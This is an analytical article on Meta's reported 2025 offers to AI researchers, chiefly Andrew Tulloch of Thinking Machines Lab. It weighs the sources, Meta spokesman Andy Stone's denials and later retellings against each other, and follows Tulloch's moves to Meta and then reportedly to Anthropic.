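Axios noted that multiple reports had credited the three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office with the $100 million signing bonus that Beyer denied. In July, Benzinga similarly combined news of Deitke's hiring with WIRED's general figures and credited him with an offer of more than $100 million. The Times later reported an even larger package, so Benzinga's guess was right about Deitke, though the same reasoning had produced a false story about Beyer.

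### A check of scale

Meta could have afforded all ten offers reported by WIRED. If each had been worth the full $300 million and everyone had accepted, they would have cost $3 billion over four years, or $750 million a year. Even if Meta had paid them entirely in stock, that annual cost would have equalled about 3.7% of its 2025 stock compensation for all employees, which was $20.4 billion according to its annual results. If each package had paid $100 million in the first year, that year would have cost about $1 billion, or 5% of the same stock compensation.

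Two Meta employees told the Times that the offers would be worth it if the new hires raised revenue by even half a percent. Half a percent of Meta's 2025 revenue was about $1 billion, which is more than the ten packages would have cost in an average year, although revenue isn't profit.

But the company-wide total can't show whether Meta paid anyone these sums. Ten packages totaling $750 million a year would account for a fifth of its $3.7 billion rise in 2025, but so would an extra $9,500 in stock for each of Meta's 78,865 employees. Meta's accounts could look the same even if all ten people had declined.

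## The offer to Andrew Tulloch and the approach to Thinking Machines Lab

The largest figure reported that summer, $1.5 billion, was for an offer that Andrew Tulloch turned down. Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched in February 2025. More than 20 of her OpenAI colleagues followed her there. By the summer, the company had about 50 employees and $2 billion from investors but had not released a product.

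Meta first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg had made Murati an offer a few months earlier and that she had refused. They gave no price. Zuckerberg had also offered to buy Safe Superintelligence, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who also co-founded OpenAI, refused. After Murati's refusal, Zuckerberg tried to recruit her staff.

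### The two reports

Kylie Robison first reported in WIRED on 29 July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, about a quarter of the staff, and had offered one of them more than $1 billion over several years. Other offers ranged from $200 million to $500 million over four years, and some people would have been guaranteed $50 million to $100 million in the first year. Nobody had accepted by then. WIRED did not name the person with the largest offer.

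The Journal named Tulloch three days later. Jin and Hagey, citing people familiar with the matter, called him Zuckerberg's "chief target" and described a billion-dollar package spread over at least six years. It could have reached $1.5 billion if he earned top bonuses and the shares did extraordinarily well. Tulloch had turned it down, and none of his colleagues had left either.

| Report | Headline value | Period | Average per year |
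|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, largest offer | More than $1 billion | Several years | More than $250 million, if over four years |
| WIRED, other offers | $200 million to $500 million | Four years | $50 million to $125 million |
| Journal, Tulloch's base package | About $1 billion | At least six years | About $167 million or less |
| Journal, Tulloch's best case | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | $250 million or less |

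The Journal's yearly averages are upper limits because the period was "at least" six years. Over eight years, the base package would average $125 million a year and the best case $187.5 million. Over six years, even the base package would have paid Tulloch almost seven times as much per year as Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, received in 2025.

The $1 billion base figure is the better measure of the offer, since the other $500 million depended on things going unusually well. But the $1 billion may also have been optimistic. If it was all ordinary stock, valued at the share price on the day of the offer, and a sixth of it vested at the end of each year, a steady rise in the share price of about 12% a year would have brought the total to $1.5 billion without any bonus. That rise would not have been extraordinary for Meta, whose shares returned about 19% a year between the end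 of 2020 and the end of 2025, going by its proxy statement. So either the Journal's sources used "extraordinary" loosely, or the $1 billion already assumed a rising share price.

A billion dollars is less strange as an offer to a founder than to an ordinary employee. Tulloch would have had to give up at least part of his stake in a company that had just raised $2 billion, and Bloomberg had reported that Meta paid larger signing bonuses to people in that position. Nobody has reported how big his stake was. He may have expected it to be worth more than Meta's offer, so his refusal doesn't prove that he put loyalty ahead of money.

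Money had kept Tulloch at Facebook once before. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was close to joining OpenAI but was "concerned about taking such a large paycut". According to the email, which Jin and Hagey quote, Facebook was paying him $800,000 a year. OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Tulloch stayed at Facebook and didn't move to OpenAI until 2023.

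### Stone's two replies

Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman who had disputed WIRED's earlier report of $300 million offers, told the magazine that Meta had made offers to only "a handful" of people at the startup, and that "there was one sizable offer, the details are off". He told the Journal that its description of the offer was "inaccurate and ridiculous", that any compensation package depended on the stock rising, and that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines Lab.

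Stone conceded more in his first reply, confirming that Meta had made several offers and that one was large. This went further than Bosworth's reply to Altman. Stone's "handful" of offers is compatible with WIRED's "more than a dozen" people approached, because Meta could have contacted that many and made offers to only five. His "one sizable offer" does conflict with WIRED's report of other large offers, unless he did not consider $200 million sizable. Those other offers have weaker support than the largest one, since Stone effectively disputed them and the Journal did not repeat them.

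The second reply is angrier but not much more specific. "Inaccurate" could refer to the base figure, the best case, the number of years or the conditions. Stone's point about the stock partly agrees with the Journal, which had already reported that the top figure depended on the share price. Taken literally, his point is wrong for ordinary restricted stock units, which are still worth something after the price falls. Stone may have meant that the headline value assumed the share price would rise. In that case the offer was worth less than $1 billion at the share price at the time, though he didn't say how much less.

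Stone did not tell either outlet what the correct figure was. A few days later he repeated "inaccurate and ridiculous" to Axios, again without giving a figure. Both replies would be true whether Meta had offered Tulloch $900 million or $150 million.

In *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*, Siegler called Meta's response a weak "non-denial" and thought the company was arguing over milestones and timing to obscure what it had done. A year later, Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* wrote instead that Stone "denies this outright". Siegler's account was more accurate, because Stone had already confirmed to WIRED that there was an offer and was disputing how it had been described.

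### Whether the reports confirm each other

Siegler wrote that the Journal had backed up WIRED's reporting. The Journal added a name, a minimum period and the conditions for the top figure, so Jin and Hagey must have had their own sources. They credited WIRED with reporting some of the details first.

But both outlets could have spoken to the same people. Only Tulloch, anyone he had told, some of his colleagues and a small group at Meta would have known the terms. Jin and Hagey also reported that Zuckerberg and Wang had "peppered him with messages", which someone close to Tulloch was well placed to know. If the same colleague spoke to both outlets, the two reports come from one source.

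The story was also good publicity for Thinking Machines Lab, which had no product to show. Jin and Hagey noted that even some of its investors did not know exactly what Murati was building. Investors and potential recruits could now read that Meta valued one of her researchers at a billion dollars and that nobody on her staff would leave. A source at the startup had good reason to quote the best-case figure, and Tulloch could use a high number in any later negotiation. These motives don't mean the sources invented anything. That August, Fortune (2025) requested interviews with Tulloch and several others who had reportedly refused huge packages, and none agreed.

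Stone's acknowledgment of "one sizable offer" is better confirmation than the agreement between the two outlets, because Meta gained nothing by admitting it. It supports the claim that Meta made one person at the startup an exceptional offer, but the reported amount still comes from unnamed sources.

### Tulloch joins Meta

In October 2025 the Journal reported that Tulloch was leaving Thinking Machines Lab for Meta after all. A spokesperson for the startup confirmed his departure and said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Meta did not respond to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* noted that the terms of his new contract were not public.

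The hire doesn't show that Tulloch accepted the package he had refused in the summer. He may have, as many readers assumed, but at least two months had passed and either side could have changed its terms. Meta might have paid more, as it had with Matt Deitke, whose offer it doubled after he refused. It might also have paid less. By late August, according to Fortune, Meta had announced a hiring freeze in its AI division, so it was no longer recruiting as freely as in July. And if Tulloch wanted to leave Thinking Machines Lab for personal reasons, he had less bargaining power than when Meta was trying to pull him away.

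His move also weakened the story that money couldn't break up the team. By spring 2026 Meta had hired five of the startup's founding members. Another co-founder, Luke Metz, went to OpenAI and then joined Meta in August 2026.

### Tulloch leaves Meta

Tulloch stayed at Meta for about eleven months. On 9 September 2026, the news site Semafor reported that he was leaving, citing one person briefed on the matter (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Tulloch had worked in TBD Lab and put off his departure until Meta launched Muse, its AI assistant, the day before.

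The Journal then published its own story. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of that story, adds that Tulloch told colleagues on the Wednesday that he was leaving, without saying where he was going. Meta declined to comment. The Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that he was joining Anthropic.

Neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed Tulloch's move to Anthropic when TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* appeared on 10 September, and his website still listed him at Meta. A day later, InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) described his new job as making Anthropic's models train and run more efficiently. InternetUA took this from another Ukrainian site and cited no statement from Anthropic, so its report does not confirm the move.

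Even if Tulloch had accepted the summer offer unchanged, he almost certainly did not receive $1 billion, let alone $1.5 billion. Both figures covered at least six years, and he worked for less than one. The amount he could have kept depends on the contract:

- If Meta had paid the $1 billion in equal monthly instalments over six years, he would have received about $153 million and given up the other $847 million.
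- If the stock vested once a year, he would have kept only his salary and any bonuses, unless he stayed on until October.
- If he had a first-year guarantee like those WIRED described for some of his colleagues, he could have kept $50 million to $100 million, depending on when it fell due and whether he had to repay any of it.

The best case was even harder to reach, because it required extraordinary stock performance and Tulloch had to stay long enough to collect the shares. Anthropic may have made up for some of what he lost by leaving. TNW had reported in August that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry, but nobody has reported what it offered him.

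### How retellings changed the story

The most common mistake was to report the offer Tulloch refused as pay he received. When he joined Meta, Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, wrote that he had "reportedly received" a package that could be worth $1.5 billion, and credited the Journal. The Journal had reported that figure for the rejected offer. When Tulloch left, Calcalist correctly wrote that he had turned the offer down, but dated the Journal's report to October 2025, the month he was hired, instead of August. That date could easily lead readers to connect the $1.5 billion with his actual contract.

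daily.dev's *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders* made the same mistake about his pay and added another, writing that Zuckerberg had made a "$1 billion acquisition offer" for the company. The Journal gave no price for the company. The billion dollars in its report was for Tulloch, so the summary probably merged Zuckerberg's approach to Murati with his later offer to one of her employees. Such a price would also make little sense for a startup that had just raised twice as much from investors.

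Tulloch became famous for a pay package he had turned down, and his actual pay was never public. Albergotti's Semafor story describes him as famous for being among the highest-paid employees in tech. He may have been one of them, but Gizmodo was more careful and wrote that nobody outside knew how much he had earned.

Other accounts described the money differently. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* refers to a package that "included bonuses worth $1.5 billion", but the Journal reported that the whole package could reach $1.5 billion, with bonuses only one part of it. There was similar confusion about Altman's $100 million figure.

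In Australia, where Tulloch grew up, Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH* put $1.5 billion in its headline, but this was the base figure of US$1 billion converted into Australian dollars. The article gives the maximum as A$2.31 billion. American headlines used the same $1.5 billion figure for the maximum package in US dollars, so anyone comparing the headlines would miss the difference.

Stone's statement about the company also changed in the retelling. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reported that he denied Meta had ever tried to acquire Thinking Machines Lab, but according to the Journal, he said only that Meta was not interested in acquiring it. He said this after Murati had reportedly turned Zuckerberg down, so it could be true even if Zuckerberg had been very interested a few months earlier.
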